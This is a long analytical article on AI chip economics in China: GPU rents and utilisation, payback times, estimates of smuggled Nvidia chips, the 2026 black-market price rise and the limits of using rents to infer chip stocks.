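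The claim that 80% sat idle is hard to believe for all new chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance alone ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to Wallstreetcn. That is nearly a quarter of the chips China added that year, by Caijing's estimate of one million. If ByteDance used nearly all of its chips, less than 80% of the total could have been idle even if nobody else used theirs. This check is rough because some of ByteDance's chips may have gone abroad. The claim is more plausible for the data centres of local governments and speculative investors, which the MIT Technology Review report covered.

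In a July 2025 Reuters report on local-government centres, carried by Malay Mail (2025), four people put utilisation at around 20 to 30%. This is nearly the same as the claim that 80% of capacity was unused, and both may come from one industry estimate. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, a commentary from an Australian security think tank, gives 20 to 30% as the low end for some western data centres. Neither article explains whether the rest of the capacity had no tenant or had tenants who seldom used it.

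Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, also put the country's utilisation at 30%. But Wallstreetcn quotes him alongside an estimate that OpenAI achieved only 32 to 36% while training GPT-4, when its chips were busy. The OpenAI figure measures the useful work a chip does as a share of its theoretical maximum. If Wu meant the same measure, 30% would be close to normal for a cluster in heavy use.

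*China sees glut of AI data centres*, a South China Morning Post article (Pan, 2024), gives an even lower figure of under 5%. That figure comes from a government research centre and refers to CPUs, the ordinary processors in every server, on privately held machines, so it has no bearing on GPUs.

The state planner's action plan sets a 60% target for the *shangjia lü* (上架率), the share of rack space that holds equipment, across all the country's data centres by the end of 2025. A centre can reach 60% with servers that nobody rents, or rent out every GPU and still miss the target because most of its racks are empty. This figure has been interpreted in the most varied ways, with Sixth Tone taking it as a goal of getting 60% of data centres online and The Strategist as a utilisation rate.

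A target for full racks may even encourage owners to install servers they don't need. SMM found that in July 2026, the only companies interested in one batch of Huawei 910B2 servers were those with many empty racks to fill.

Other figures are counts of data-centre projects. MIT Technology Review reported more than 500 announced projects and at least 150 finished centres. The other 350 or so were incomplete or had never been started, so most had no chips to leave idle. A Reuters review of procurement documents found over 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The cancellations suggest investors expected poor returns, but also kept more chips off the market.

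The vacancy claims also date from March and July 2025, months after the last reliable H100 rent.

### The rent at which an owner switches off

Once an owner has bought a server, leaving it off does not bring the money back. Renting it out makes sense at any price above the costs that switching off would avoid, which are mainly electricity. Economists call this the shut-down rule. For a server with eight H100s, the monthly cost is roughly:

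10 kW × 1.3 × 720 hours × 0.5 yuan per kWh = 4,680 yuan

The 1.3 accounts for cooling and other overheads. The data centre draws 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers.

None of the three assumptions is far off. Nvidia gives 10.2 kW as the maximum for its own eight-H100 server, so 10 kW is right for a machine at full load and too high for most months. The overhead of 1.3 is a little low. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* puts the national average at 1.48 by the end of an earlier government plan, although the current plan's target for new large centres is 1.25 or less. Electricity prices vary by region and contract, but even with an overhead of 1.48 and a price of 1 yuan per kWh, twice the assumed price, the monthly cost would be about 10,700 yuan, or 14% of the October 2024 rent of 75,000 yuan.

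The lessor usually pays this bill, as it does under SMM's standard terms. At 75,000 yuan a month, the owner would keep about 70,000 before tax, staff and repairs. An owner with an idle H100 server could have rented it out for 60,000, or even 30,000, and still been much better off than with no customer. If thousands of owners had had idle servers, they would have undercut one another until they found customers or the rent fell close to the running cost. Rents may still have been falling in October 2024, so owners may not have finished undercutting one another. But a rent 16 times the electricity cost is good evidence that owners did not have large numbers of H100s that they were free to rent out but could not find customers for.

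The accounts of at least one lessor fit this. 利通电子 (Litong Electronics) held 15,000 petaflops of computing power in 2024 and rented out 13,000, so its occupancy was 87%, up from 67% in 2023. Both 2024 petaflop figures include about 3,000 in South-East Asia that Litong rented and sublet. Without that capacity, occupancy was 83%. Litong is not typical, though, because it buys or leases servers to suit particular customers, and so should have fewer empty ones than an investor who built first and looked for tenants later.

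### Reasons to leave a server off

The shut-down rule works best for one more server in a site that is already busy. A nearly empty site needs technicians, a network connection and basic cooling however few customers it has. Suppose that these cost 300,000 yuan a month. The number of H100 servers the site must rent out to cover them is:

300,000 ÷ (75,000 − 4,680) ≈ 4.3

A site with H100 servers would need to rent out only five to make staying open worthwhile. If it held Huawei 910B2 servers at 13,500 yuan a month instead, with the same electricity bill, it would need to rent out about 34. A small centre with low-rent chips may save money by staying closed, but one with H100s would save money by closing only if it had almost no tenants.

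Long contracts can hide idle chips. Liu Jingqian, an AI expert at China Telecom, told Wallstreetcn that lessors made leading companies sign long leases whether or not they needed the capacity. 利通电子's contracts all ran for at least 36 months. A chip on such a lease counts as occupied even if the tenant hardly uses it. But tenants have the same incentive as owners to earn money from unused servers, and start-ups abroad resold their spare GPU time in 2024. Unless their leases forbid it, tenants should sublet their idle chips, which would pull rents down.

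Owners may also refuse to cut prices. Take a lessor with 100 servers, of which 80 are rented at 75,000 yuan. If the only way to fill the other 20 is to charge every customer 60,000, the lessor gains nothing:

80 × 75,000 = 100 × 60,000 = 6 million yuan a month

Cutting the rent to fill the empty servers would leave the lessor worse off after it paid for the extra electricity. A lower rent could also make it harder to borrow against the servers. These reasons could explain why a fifth of a lessor's servers are empty, but they are a poor explanation for four-fifths being empty. An owner with hardly any tenants has little rental income to lose and should be the first to cut prices.

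Subsidies are the most popular explanation for the empty centres. In 2022, Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to serve the crowded east coast from data centres in the west, where energy is cheaper. The AI boom followed within a year. According to the Reuters review in Malay Mail, state spending on computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, with another 12.4 billion spent by July 2025, mostly in Xinjiang in the far west.

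Local governments offered subsidies, cheap rents and tax breaks to attract investment and economic growth. Shaanxi was not one of the programme's chosen hubs, but it built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist. An employee of a chip start-up told Pan that provinces gave little thought to how a centre would operate once built. Many private investors knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans, according to AIwire. A project manager told Reuters that they expected the government and state companies to become their customers.

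These motives explain why people built centres without customers, but not why an owner would turn customers away afterwards, since a subsidised H100 server also earns about 70,000 yuan a month more when rented than when switched off. Electricity subsidies make it even more attractive to keep servers running. Since November 2025, data centres that use Chinese chips have been able to reclaim up to half of their electricity costs, which could cut the bill in the example to 2,340 yuan.

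The cheap power that drew investors west matters surprisingly little for H100s. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 in parts of the east. These are not the full prices that data centres pay, but they indicate the possible saving for a server that uses 9,360 kilowatt-hours a month:

9,360 × (0.43 − 0.19) ≈ 2,250 yuan

That is 3% of a rent of 75,000. An extra empty month every three years would cancel it out.

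A simpler explanation for the empty government centres is that most of them had few H100s. Pan reports that many had tacit orders to prefer domestic chips. China Mobile's centre in the north-eastern city of Harbin, for example, runs on 18,000 domestic chips. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that domestic GPUs work only with certain models, so anyone who wants to train or run a foreign model needs Nvidia cards. If most of the idle chips in these centres were Chinese-made, they would have had little effect on H100 rents.

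Some centres had suitable chips but too few of them. Hong Rui, co-founder of a computing company, told Wallstreetcn that the builders of some early centres chose machines for pre-training but installed only a few dozen to a couple of hundred, far too few for that work. So the country could be short of training capacity while machines bought for training sat unused.

Beijing also treated the problem as building without customers. In 2025 the state planner banned local governments from small computing projects and tightened its scrutiny of new projects. A person familiar with its plans told Reuters that developers would need an agreement with a buyer for the computing power and would have to meet a minimum utilisation rate.

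### Does a five-year payback imply empty servers?

36Kr's source said in October 2024 that an H100 computing centre could take more than five years to break even. A server rented continuously at 75,000 yuan a month would bring in 4.5 million yuan over five years, nearly twice the 2.3 million yuan that a server cost that autumn. The source therefore seems to have expected servers to be empty about half the time.

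But the server is only part of the cost of a computing centre. The table adds other costs one by one and shows what share of the time a server must be rented to recover the total in exactly five years. It assumes 10,000 yuan a month for space, staff and repairs, and another 30% of the server's price for networking and the building. Interest is 5% a year, with half of the purchase cost outstanding on average. From the second row on, 4,680 yuan for electricity comes off each month's rent.

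| Costs included | Total to recover per server | Occupancy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Server only | 2.30 million yuan | 51% |
| Plus electricity, space, staff and repairs | 2.90 million yuan | 69% |
| Plus networking and building | 3.59 million yuan | 85% |
| Plus interest | 3.96 million yuan | 94% |

A half-empty centre and an almost full one can therefore have the same payback time. An owner who had paid 3 million yuan at the peak would not break even in five years, even with a permanent tenant and no interest to pay. The owner would have to recover 4.5 million yuan, but the rent after electricity would come to only 4.2 million.

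The estimate in Wallstreetcn of more than seven years at 60% occupancy gives a similar answer. Ignoring running costs, payback time is inversely proportional to occupancy:

60% × 7 ÷ 5 = 84%

On that basis, a centre that breaks even in five years is 84% full, or somewhat less after allowing for running costs.

利通电子's contracts show that payback can be slow even without any vacancy. At the end of 2024, its three-year contracts were worth 2.51 billion yuan, against 2.10 billion of equipment. Its five-year contracts were worth only 492 million, against 453 million:

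three-year contracts: 36 × 2.10 ÷ 2.51 ≈ 30 months

five-year contracts: 60 × 453 ÷ 492 ≈ 55 months

These payback times assume that the customers pay in full, and they leave out running costs. With running costs included, the servers in the five-year contracts would probably take about as long to pay off as 36Kr's source said, or longer, even though all of them are rented. The filing does not identify the chips, so the contracts may not be for H100s.

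A five-year payback was unattractive mainly because nobody knew whether the chips would still earn money by then. The cloud company UCloud (优刻得) used to write off its GPU servers over four years, so a server with a five-year payback would have shown a loss on paper. It has since extended the period to five years, and the Shanghai exchange asked it to explain the change, according to UCloud's *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026).

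### Sold-out 4090s and unwanted Ascends

By July 2026, some chips were scarce in China while others went unrented. The table gives SMM's monthly rents for eight-card servers for July 1–8.

| Server | Yuan per month | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 75,000–80,000 | Tight |
| Huawei Ascend 910B2 | 13,500–15,000 | Few customers |
| Nvidia A100, 40 GB | 8,500 | Little demand |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | About 7,000 | Large clusters sold out |

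A 910B2 server cost about twice as much to rent as a 4090 server, yet operators struggled to find customers for the 910B2 while large 4090 clusters had sold out. So a low rent does not show that a chip is idle. The server may just have been cheap to buy. SMM calculated that the newer RTX 5090, rented at 11,500 yuan a month, would pay for itself in three years if it cost about 400,000 yuan. SMM gives that as the price per card, but it is close to 36 months' rent for a whole server, which is 414,000 yuan.

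The 910B2 also exposes a weakness in the shut-down argument. Its owners were asking almost three times the electricity cost in the H100 example, and probably more than three times their own, while servers stood unrented. Under the rule, they should have cut the rent. They may have done so in private, since these are asking prices, or a lower price may not have attracted customers who needed the servers in their own data centres. A rent well above running costs therefore does not prove that every chip is rented. The argument is stronger for the H100, because its rent was much further above its running costs and it suits a much wider range of customers.

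SMM reports that Huawei's newer Ascend 910C was in short supply and that one operator had already found customers for a whole batch. The 910B2's Chinese origin therefore does not fully explain its problem. Customers also distinguished between versions of the A100, preferring the one with 80 gigabytes of memory to the one with 40.

Location seems to have mattered less than the type of chip. In July, SMM reported that a supplier in Inner Mongolia, far from the main technology centres, was asking 80,000 yuan a month for H100 servers. A month later, it reported that a data centre in the wealthy coastal province of Zhejiang was asking 76,000. These are only two asking prices, and one potential customer thought the first was too high, but they don't suggest that H100s in remote places had to be cheap. By contrast, one of the operators with unwanted 910B2s was in the Yangtze River Delta, one of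 the richest parts of the country.

Small centres had also become more useful. CAICT advises that training a large general model takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end cards, whereas a few hundred petaflops (a few hundred H100s) is enough to fine-tune smaller models or run finished ones. As inference grew, small centres could serve more customers. By the end of July 2026, telecom operators and large platforms were taking over Nvidia GPUs scattered among small and medium-sized data centres and subletting them together, according to SMM's *NVIDIA GPU 부족으로 전대 물결 촉발, 분산 자원 통합이 주류로 부상* (2026). They found this cheaper than buying new chips, though SMM warned that using machines from so many places made it harder to provide a consistent service.

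## What do rents reveal about smuggled chips?

The low rents of 2024 showed that US export controls had not made Nvidia chips scarce in China, but they did not show how many chips smugglers had brought in. Rents fall when chips are plentiful relative to demand, whether or not the chips arrived legally. Black-market purchase prices are a better guide to smuggling because they rise when servers become harder to smuggle in. After a US crackdown, the Chinese price of a B300 server roughly doubled in 2026, while H100s still seemed to rent for slightly less in China than abroad.

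### Six dollars in China, ten in America

The idea that cheap rents reveal smuggling comes mainly from a Financial Times survey of September 2024, which Creative Collaboration's *Nvidia’s AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US* (2024) reprints. Four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a basic server with eight A100s, while small American ones charged about $10. People in the industry told the newspaper that such prices suggested Nvidia chips were plentiful and the export rules were being evaded. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* describes "gaping holes" in the controls, but bases this more on open advertising of the chips than on the rents.

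A100s rented for 40% less in China than in the United States, which is good evidence against a severe shortage. The argument for smuggling is that an effective ban would have made the chips scarce in China and pushed rents above American ones. But low rents are evidence of smuggling only if the chips had no other source and Chinese customers wanted them as much as American customers did.

The founder of a Chinese start-up gave the newspaper a further reason to suspect smuggling. Big companies have to think about compliance and avoid smuggled chips, he said, while small vendors worry less. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small clouds for similar servers, as one would expect if the small clouds had a cheap supply that the big ones refused. But large clouds also charge more in America:

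| Eight A100s, dollars per hour | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Small clouds | 6 | 10 |
| Large clouds | 12–24 | 15–32 |
| Large clouds as a multiple of small | 2–4 | 1.5–3.2 |

The American range is for Amazon Web Services, and the Chinese one comes from applying the survey's multiples to $6. American clouds can buy A100s legally, so smuggling can't explain why the large ones there charge up to three times as much as the small ones. Customers pay more for reliability and security, and the same is probably true in China. After discounts, Alibaba and ByteDance charged about as much as Amazon, so only the small clouds' prices clearly differed between the two countries.

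### Other reasons for a low rent

The A100 is a poor chip for this test because China imported it legally for about two years. ByteDance obtained many GPUs of that generation before the 2022 cut-off, according to TechPowerUp. Nvidia could still sell the A800 there until late 2023. A small cloud provider offering A100s in September 2024 could have bought them legally in 2021, or second-hand from a company that had.

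Demand was also weak. The survey came out in the middle of the 2024 slump, when many Chinese firms had stopped training their own models. To see why this matters, suppose that rent is proportional to demand divided by the number of chips. A rent 40% below the American level then has two simple explanations:

more chips for the same demand: 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67, or 67% more chips

less demand for the same chips: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, or 40% less demand

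The real relationship is certainly less tidy, but the problem remains. A rent depends on both supply and demand, and the survey measured neither.

The head of a small Chinese cloud offered another explanation. Engineers and power were cheap and competition fierce, he told the Financial Times, which helped to offset the higher prices that lessors paid for smuggled chips. Electricity can't account for much of the $4 gap, however. Nvidia's own eight-A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts. With the overhead and electricity price used earlier for the H100, the hourly cost is:

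6.5 kW × 1.3 × 0.5 yuan ≈ 4.2 yuan, or $0.59

If American electricity cost twice as much, the difference would be another $0.59, or 15% of the gap. The effect of wages depends on the size of the business. If a Chinese engineer earns $100,000 a year less than an American one, the saving per server-hour is about $0.12 when each engineer looks after 100 servers, and $1.16, or 29% of the gap, when each looks after ten. Cheap labour could therefore matter for a very small cloud, but even then wages and electricity together would explain less than half the gap.

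The lack of manufacturer support may explain some of the remaining price difference. Nvidia refuses to support or repair restricted products, so a customer who rents a smuggled server takes on more risk of a breakdown and should expect a discount. That discount would reflect the added risk rather than a plentiful supply of smuggled servers. The survey compared basic configurations in both countries, but the reprint does not specify whether the A100s had 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory or the required rental period.

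The H100 is a better test, since US rules barred it from China from the start. Almost any H100 server in a Chinese data centre must have reached it despite those rules, so a rental market for them is stronger evidence of smuggling than any particular rent. In October 2024, H100 rents in China were less than 10% below those abroad, a far smaller gap than the 40% in the A100 survey.

H100s cost more to buy in China. Salespeople in Shenzhen's main electronics market quoted $23,000 to $30,000 for a card, and online sellers $31,000 to $33,000, while Nvidia charged its customers $20,000 to $23,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, the markup was 23% in the market and 49% online. Smuggling had therefore made H100s available in China, but at a premium. A lessor who paid that premium and charged the world rental price earned less than a foreign competitor, unless its other costs were much lower.

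### Direct estimates of smuggling

The same start-up founder guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s. The most thorough published estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Equivalence is based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a newer Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100.

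Epoch estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch lowers this count to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives about 700,000.

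The detection rate is the weakest part of the first method. Epoch's best guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range runs from 10% to 80%, and the same list of cases implies eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

Two cases make up 89% of the list's total, and neither allegation has been proven in court. Chips that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted account for about 141,000 H100 equivalents, and chips apparently missing from a Singaporean cloud company account for another 111,000. The Supermicro indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest a larger share. Epoch allows for this by varying the size of each case in its simulations.

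Earlier estimates are lower but well within Epoch's ranges. The table gives them in H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), Center for a New American Security | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

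This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate on the one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch's count of sellers closely follows the think tank's method.

Epoch also divides its estimate for 2024 by quarter, which allows a comparison with the Financial Times survey. About 68% of that year's smuggled chips arrived by the end of September:

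0.68 × 169,000 chips ≈ 115,000

Epoch assumes that about 83% of the 115,000 chips smuggled in 2024, or some 95,000, were H100s or H200s. That is close to the founder's guess of more than 100,000, although his guess may also include chips that arrived in 2023. The other 17%, mostly A100s, would be only about 20,000 chips. If that is right, smuggled A100s could fill about 2,500 servers, and legal imports could easily have affected the rents the newspaper found more than smuggling did.

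A second Financial Times investigation, which Ars Technica carried in July 2025 as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, estimated the trade at $1 billion over the roughly three months after Washington restricted the H20. Epoch converts that sum into roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents, and more than half of the chips are Nvidia's B200. That is enough for 3,000 servers and about a third of the number Epoch's median implies for an average quarter of 2025. Some of these chips may also be part of the Supermicro case, so adding the two figures could double-count them.

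There are no reliable Chinese rental prices from those months to compare with the smuggling trade. The period would otherwise have been ideal for testing whether rents respond to smuggling, because the legal supply of H20s stopped while the black market was busy.

### The crackdown of 2026

Washington tightened enforcement at the end of 2025. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder over the alleged $2.5 billion scheme, and Taiwan and Malaysia then opened investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. If smuggled chips had been keeping prices down, prices should have risen once fewer arrived.

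Purchase prices rose. The table shows the prices Chinese traders gave the Financial Times for a 2026 report, along with Pan and colleagues' figure for the American price of a B300 server.

| Product | Late 2025 or start of 2026 | Later in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server, China | About 200,000 yuan | Up to 600,000 yuan | Up to 200% |
| RTX 6000 Pro card, China | About 50,000 yuan | Up to 130,000 yuan | Up to 160% |
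| B300 server, China | 4 million yuan | Over 8 million yuan | Over 100% |
| B300 server, United States | $500,000 | $550,000 | 10% |

The A100 and RTX 6000 Pro figures somewhat overstate the change because they run from a typical price at the start to the highest price at the end. Tom's Hardware converts 600,000 yuan into both $82,000 and $67,000. At April's exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar, 600,000 yuan was about $88,000.

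The B300 evidence is stronger, since two news organisations found similar prices. Reuters reported in April that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan. 钛媒体 reported that a contract signed in June, which Maixinlin later cancelled, set a price of 6.95 million yuan per server, including tax. 钛媒体 does not identify the chips, but the price is almost exactly the one Reuters reported. The supplier blamed its failure to deliver on a shortage further up the supply chain, so even at 7 million yuan, a buyer could not count on getting the machines.

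Comparing China with America removes the part of the increase that affected everyone, such as dearer memory chips. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the Chinese price rose by 75% and the American one by 10%:

1.75 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.59, an increase of 59% specific to China

The premium over the American price rose from about 17% to 86%, using April's exchange rate for both dates. The smuggling crackdown probably caused much of this. Sources told Reuters that prices rose sharply after the black market came under pressure, and a trader in Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices* said that loopholes were narrowing and middlemen faced growing risk. But Chinese demand was also booming, and the H200s that might have met some of it had not arrived.

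The premium is harder to calculate for the later price because reports of the US price differ. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* reports that the Financial Times compared its 8 million yuan price with a US retail price of about $400,000. Reuters's sources put the US price at $550,000. The Chinese premium is 193% using the Financial Times's US price and 113% using Reuters's. The two US prices may be for different configurations, or one may leave out costs that the other includes.

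In November, Downing reported a black-market price of $2.8 million (19 million yuan) for a B300 "rack". That is more than twice the mid-year price of a server, but a rack can hold several servers, so it is evidence that prices had doubled again only if this rack held just one.

Black-market prices depend on more than enforcement. The RTX 4090 also needs a US licence for export to China, but 钛媒体 reports that the price of one version fell from 27,000 yuan in June to 14,000 in December. Foreign traders were coming to Shenzhen to buy consumer graphics cards, which one Russian buyer estimated were 10 to 15% cheaper there. US enforcement had not obviously eased, so weaker demand is the likelier explanation for the price drop.

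### Did Chinese rents overtake American ones?

The Financial Times surveyed rents again in 2026 and found that GPU rents in China matched or exceeded American ones. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that smuggled chips no longer provided a discount. The Tom's Hardware account gives no rents and does not specify the chips, so the claim needs checking against other prices.

H100 rents do not show a premium in China. SMM's composite for November, reported by Yicai Global, was $2.42 per GPU-hour, 12% less than the $2.74 EconoTimes gave for completed rentals abroad in October.

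Without the 13% tax that SMM includes, the Chinese rent is about $2.14, or 22% below the foreign rent. Differences between the two measures could explain the gap, but there is no sign that H100s were more expensive to rent in China.

That was also true in July, closer to the newspaper's report, when even Chinese asking prices were below April's world price for one-year contracts.

The newspaper's claim is more believable for the B300, since the highest Chinese rent in April was above the world rent for Blackwell chips in July. Prices from later in the year are inconclusive. EconoTimes put the world rent of a B300 at $10.85 in late November, more than twice what Chinese customers had paid in April, but that may be a price for short rentals, and there is no Chinese B300 rent from the same weeks to compare it with.

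If the newspaper surveyed A100s, as it had in 2024, its finding is hard to reconcile with SMM's price list. In July, SMM listed a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s at 8,500 yuan a month, or $1.73 an hour. American rents would have had to fall by more than 80% from $10 an hour in 2024 to match that. The survey may have covered the 80-gigabyte version, which customers preferred.

World rents were rising throughout this period, so a higher Chinese rent alone would not show that the crackdown had worked. Nvidia said in November that customers abroad and elsewhere were renewing some multi-year leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the old rent, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch, according to 张 (2026), in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*. What matters is whether Chinese rents rose compared with those elsewhere:

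October 2024: 1.82 ÷ 2.00 = 0.91

autumn 2026: 2.42 ÷ 2.74 ≈ 0.88

On these figures, H100s in China rented for about 90% of the foreign price both before and after the crackdown. The quotes are too rough to rule out a change of 10 or 20% in that ratio. But if the crackdown had made H100s very scarce in China, as the rise in purchase prices might suggest, the ratio should have risen noticeably.

One reason it did not is that the chips already in China stay there when new deliveries stop. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 works out to about 40,000 smuggled H100 equivalents a month. If smuggling had stopped for six months, China would have missed out on about 240,000, or 12% of the roughly two million that Epoch's figures imply for the whole country. A shortfall of that size should raise rents gradually, whereas a company trying to buy a new B300 server feels the effect at once because it has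 to compete for whatever still arrives.

### Annual rent and purchase price

Dividing a year's rent by the purchase price shows how much an owner earns for each yuan spent on a server, before electricity and other costs. Investors in housing use the same ratio. For a server that always has a tenant:

ratio = 12 × monthly rent ÷ purchase price

H100, October 2024: 12 × 75,000 ÷ 2.5 million = 36%

B300, April 2026: 12 × 190,000 ÷ 7 million ≈ 33%

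The H100 purchase price comes from a data-centre vendor in the Financial Times survey, who said it had fallen from a peak of 3.2 million yuan after the October 2023 export rule. The table's American row combines April's purchase price with July's world rent for Blackwell chips, and its A100 row uses the highest price that traders reported.

| Server | Annual rent | Purchase price | Ratio | Months of rent to recover the price |
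|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, China, early 2024 | 1.8 million yuan | 3.2 million yuan | 56% | 21 |
| H100, China, October 2024 | 900,000 yuan | 2.5 million yuan | 36% | 33 |
| B300, China, at the late-2025 price | 2.28 million yuan | 4 million yuan | 57% | 21 |
| B300, China, April 2026 | 2.28 million yuan | 7 million yuan | 33% | 37 |
| B300, United States, 2026 | $282,000 | $550,000 | 51% | 23 |
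| A100 (40 GB), China, mid-2026 | 102,000 yuan | 600,000 yuan | 17% | 71 |

Someone who bought a B300 server in China in April 2026, during a worldwide boom, needed longer to earn back the price than someone who bought an H100 server in the slump of 2024. People who already owned servers did much better from the boom. An owner who had paid 4 million yuan in late 2025 could earn that back in less than two years at April's rent, or sell the server for far more than it had cost.

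A low ratio can make sense if the buyer expects the server to keep its value. Suppose that interest and running costs each take 5% of the purchase price a year. If the server also loses 40% of its value in a year, the rent has to cover 50% of the price. If it loses only 20%, the rent has to cover 30%. The same B300 rent then supports very different purchase prices:

fast loss of value: 2.28 million ÷ 0.50 ≈ 4.6 million yuan

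slow loss of value: 2.28 million ÷ 0.30 = 7.6 million yuan

A crackdown can therefore raise the purchase price by more than half without changing today's rent, as long as buyers believe that replacements will be hard to find and that the server will still be valuable in a few years. This would explain most of the increase between late 2025 and April 2026, though the percentages are assumptions. Some buyers may also have needed the machines for their own models and never compared buying with renting.

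Chinese companies could also rent GPUs abroad until November 2026, which kept Chinese rents close to the world price. This did not hold down purchase prices, because a company that wanted a server in its own Chinese data centre could not legally import one. The April figures fit this explanation. Renting a B300 in China that month cost up to about 18% more than the world rent in July, while buying one cost 86% more than in America.

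Fear of US sanctions has the opposite effect. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books. If they rent instead, rents should rise relative to purchase prices. The ratio was still low, which suggests that this effect was weaker than the other two.

The A100's ratio of 17% is so low that the rent and the purchase price are probably for different products. At 8,500 yuan a month, an owner would need almost six years to recover 600,000 yuan, even with no running costs, and the chip was already six years old. The highest purchase prices may have been for 80-gigabyte servers, while SMM's rent was for the less popular 40-gigabyte version. At the earlier purchase price of 200,000 yuan, the ratio would be 51%, in line with the B300 in America.

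The November limits on renting abroad could bring Chinese rents and purchase prices closer together. If a B300 server in China earned 51% of its price a year in rent, as one in America does, and the price stayed at 7 million yuan, the monthly rent would be about 299,000 yuan rather than April's 190,000. Purchase prices could fall instead, especially if B300s that sellers abroad can no longer supply to Chinese customers reach China.

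## Can rents be used to estimate how many AI chips China has?

Rents cannot be used to estimate how many AI chips China has. They depend on how much GPU time owners offer relative to how much customers want, so a country with 100,000 chips and one with ten million could have the same rent. A change in rents gives some information about supply, but only to someone who also knows how demand grew, how strongly customers react to price and what share of the chips is for rent. Direct counts are imprecise but far more useful. Most give a total of one to two million H100 equivalents inside China at the end of 2025.

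### What a change in rent implies

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Rents fell in 2024 and rose in 2026 while that growth continued. Their direction depended on whether demand was growing more slowly or faster than supply:

ln(P1/P0) = (growth of demand − growth of supply) ÷ elasticity

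P0 and P1 are the rents before and after the change, and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rates are also logarithms, so a doubling counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. "Demand" here means the GPU-hours customers would want if the rent had stayed the same. Elasticity measures how strongly they react to the rent. If it is 2, a 1% higher rent cuts the hours they want by about 2%.

In a simple model of the market, customers want D ÷ P^elasticity hours and owners offer S hours. The rent P settles where the two are equal, so P^elasticity = D ÷ S. Taking logarithms at two dates and subtracting gives the formula.

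The model assumes that owners offer every rentable chip at whatever price they can get. If they leave some servers switched off rather than cut their prices, those servers don't affect the rent, and an estimate based on rents will miss them.

H100 rents in China roughly halved in 2024, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. Supply must therefore have outgrown demand by a factor of 2^elasticity:

elasticity 0.5: 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4

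elasticity 1: 2^1 = 2

elasticity 2: 2^2 = 4

The middle result means only that supply doubled relative to demand. Supply could have doubled while demand stayed flat, stayed flat while demand halved, or quadrupled while demand doubled. The quotes behind the halving in rents are also rough. If rents actually fell by anywhere from 25% to 60%, supply could have grown relative to demand by a factor of anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.

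World rents show how little the direction of a rent says about the number of chips. Suppose that the elasticity is 1 and that supply kept to Emberson's average pace throughout. SemiAnalysis's composite fell by 32% over nine months of 2024, and its one-year contract rents rose by 38% over the five months to March 2026:

2024: supply × 2.4, rent × 0.68, so demand × 1.7

2025–26: supply × 1.6, rent × 1.38, so demand × 2.3

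The stock grows at the same pace in both periods, and only the growth of demand differs.

### How strongly do customers react to price?

Nobody seems to have published a measured price elasticity of demand for GPU time. It is probably low in the short run, because a company with paying users or a half-trained model can't easily do without its GPUs. Over a year or more, customers have time to adjust. Wang Yan, who rents out computing power to university laboratories, told 豹变 that he expected high costs to cool the AI model business in 2027 and drive out start-ups with little money.

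Wang also said that companies running finished models can often manage with consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 or 5090. Since some customers can switch to another chip when the H100's rent rises, demand for the H100 should be more elastic than demand for GPU time as a whole. An elasticity estimated for one chip would not apply to another chip or to the whole market.

CAICT's growth rates, by which demand outgrew supply 2.27-fold in the year to early 2026, allow a rough test. The formula turns them into a predicted rent:

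elasticity 0.5: 2.27^2 ≈ 5.2 times the old rent

elasticity 1: 2.27 times

elasticity 2: 2.27^0.5 ≈ 1.5 times

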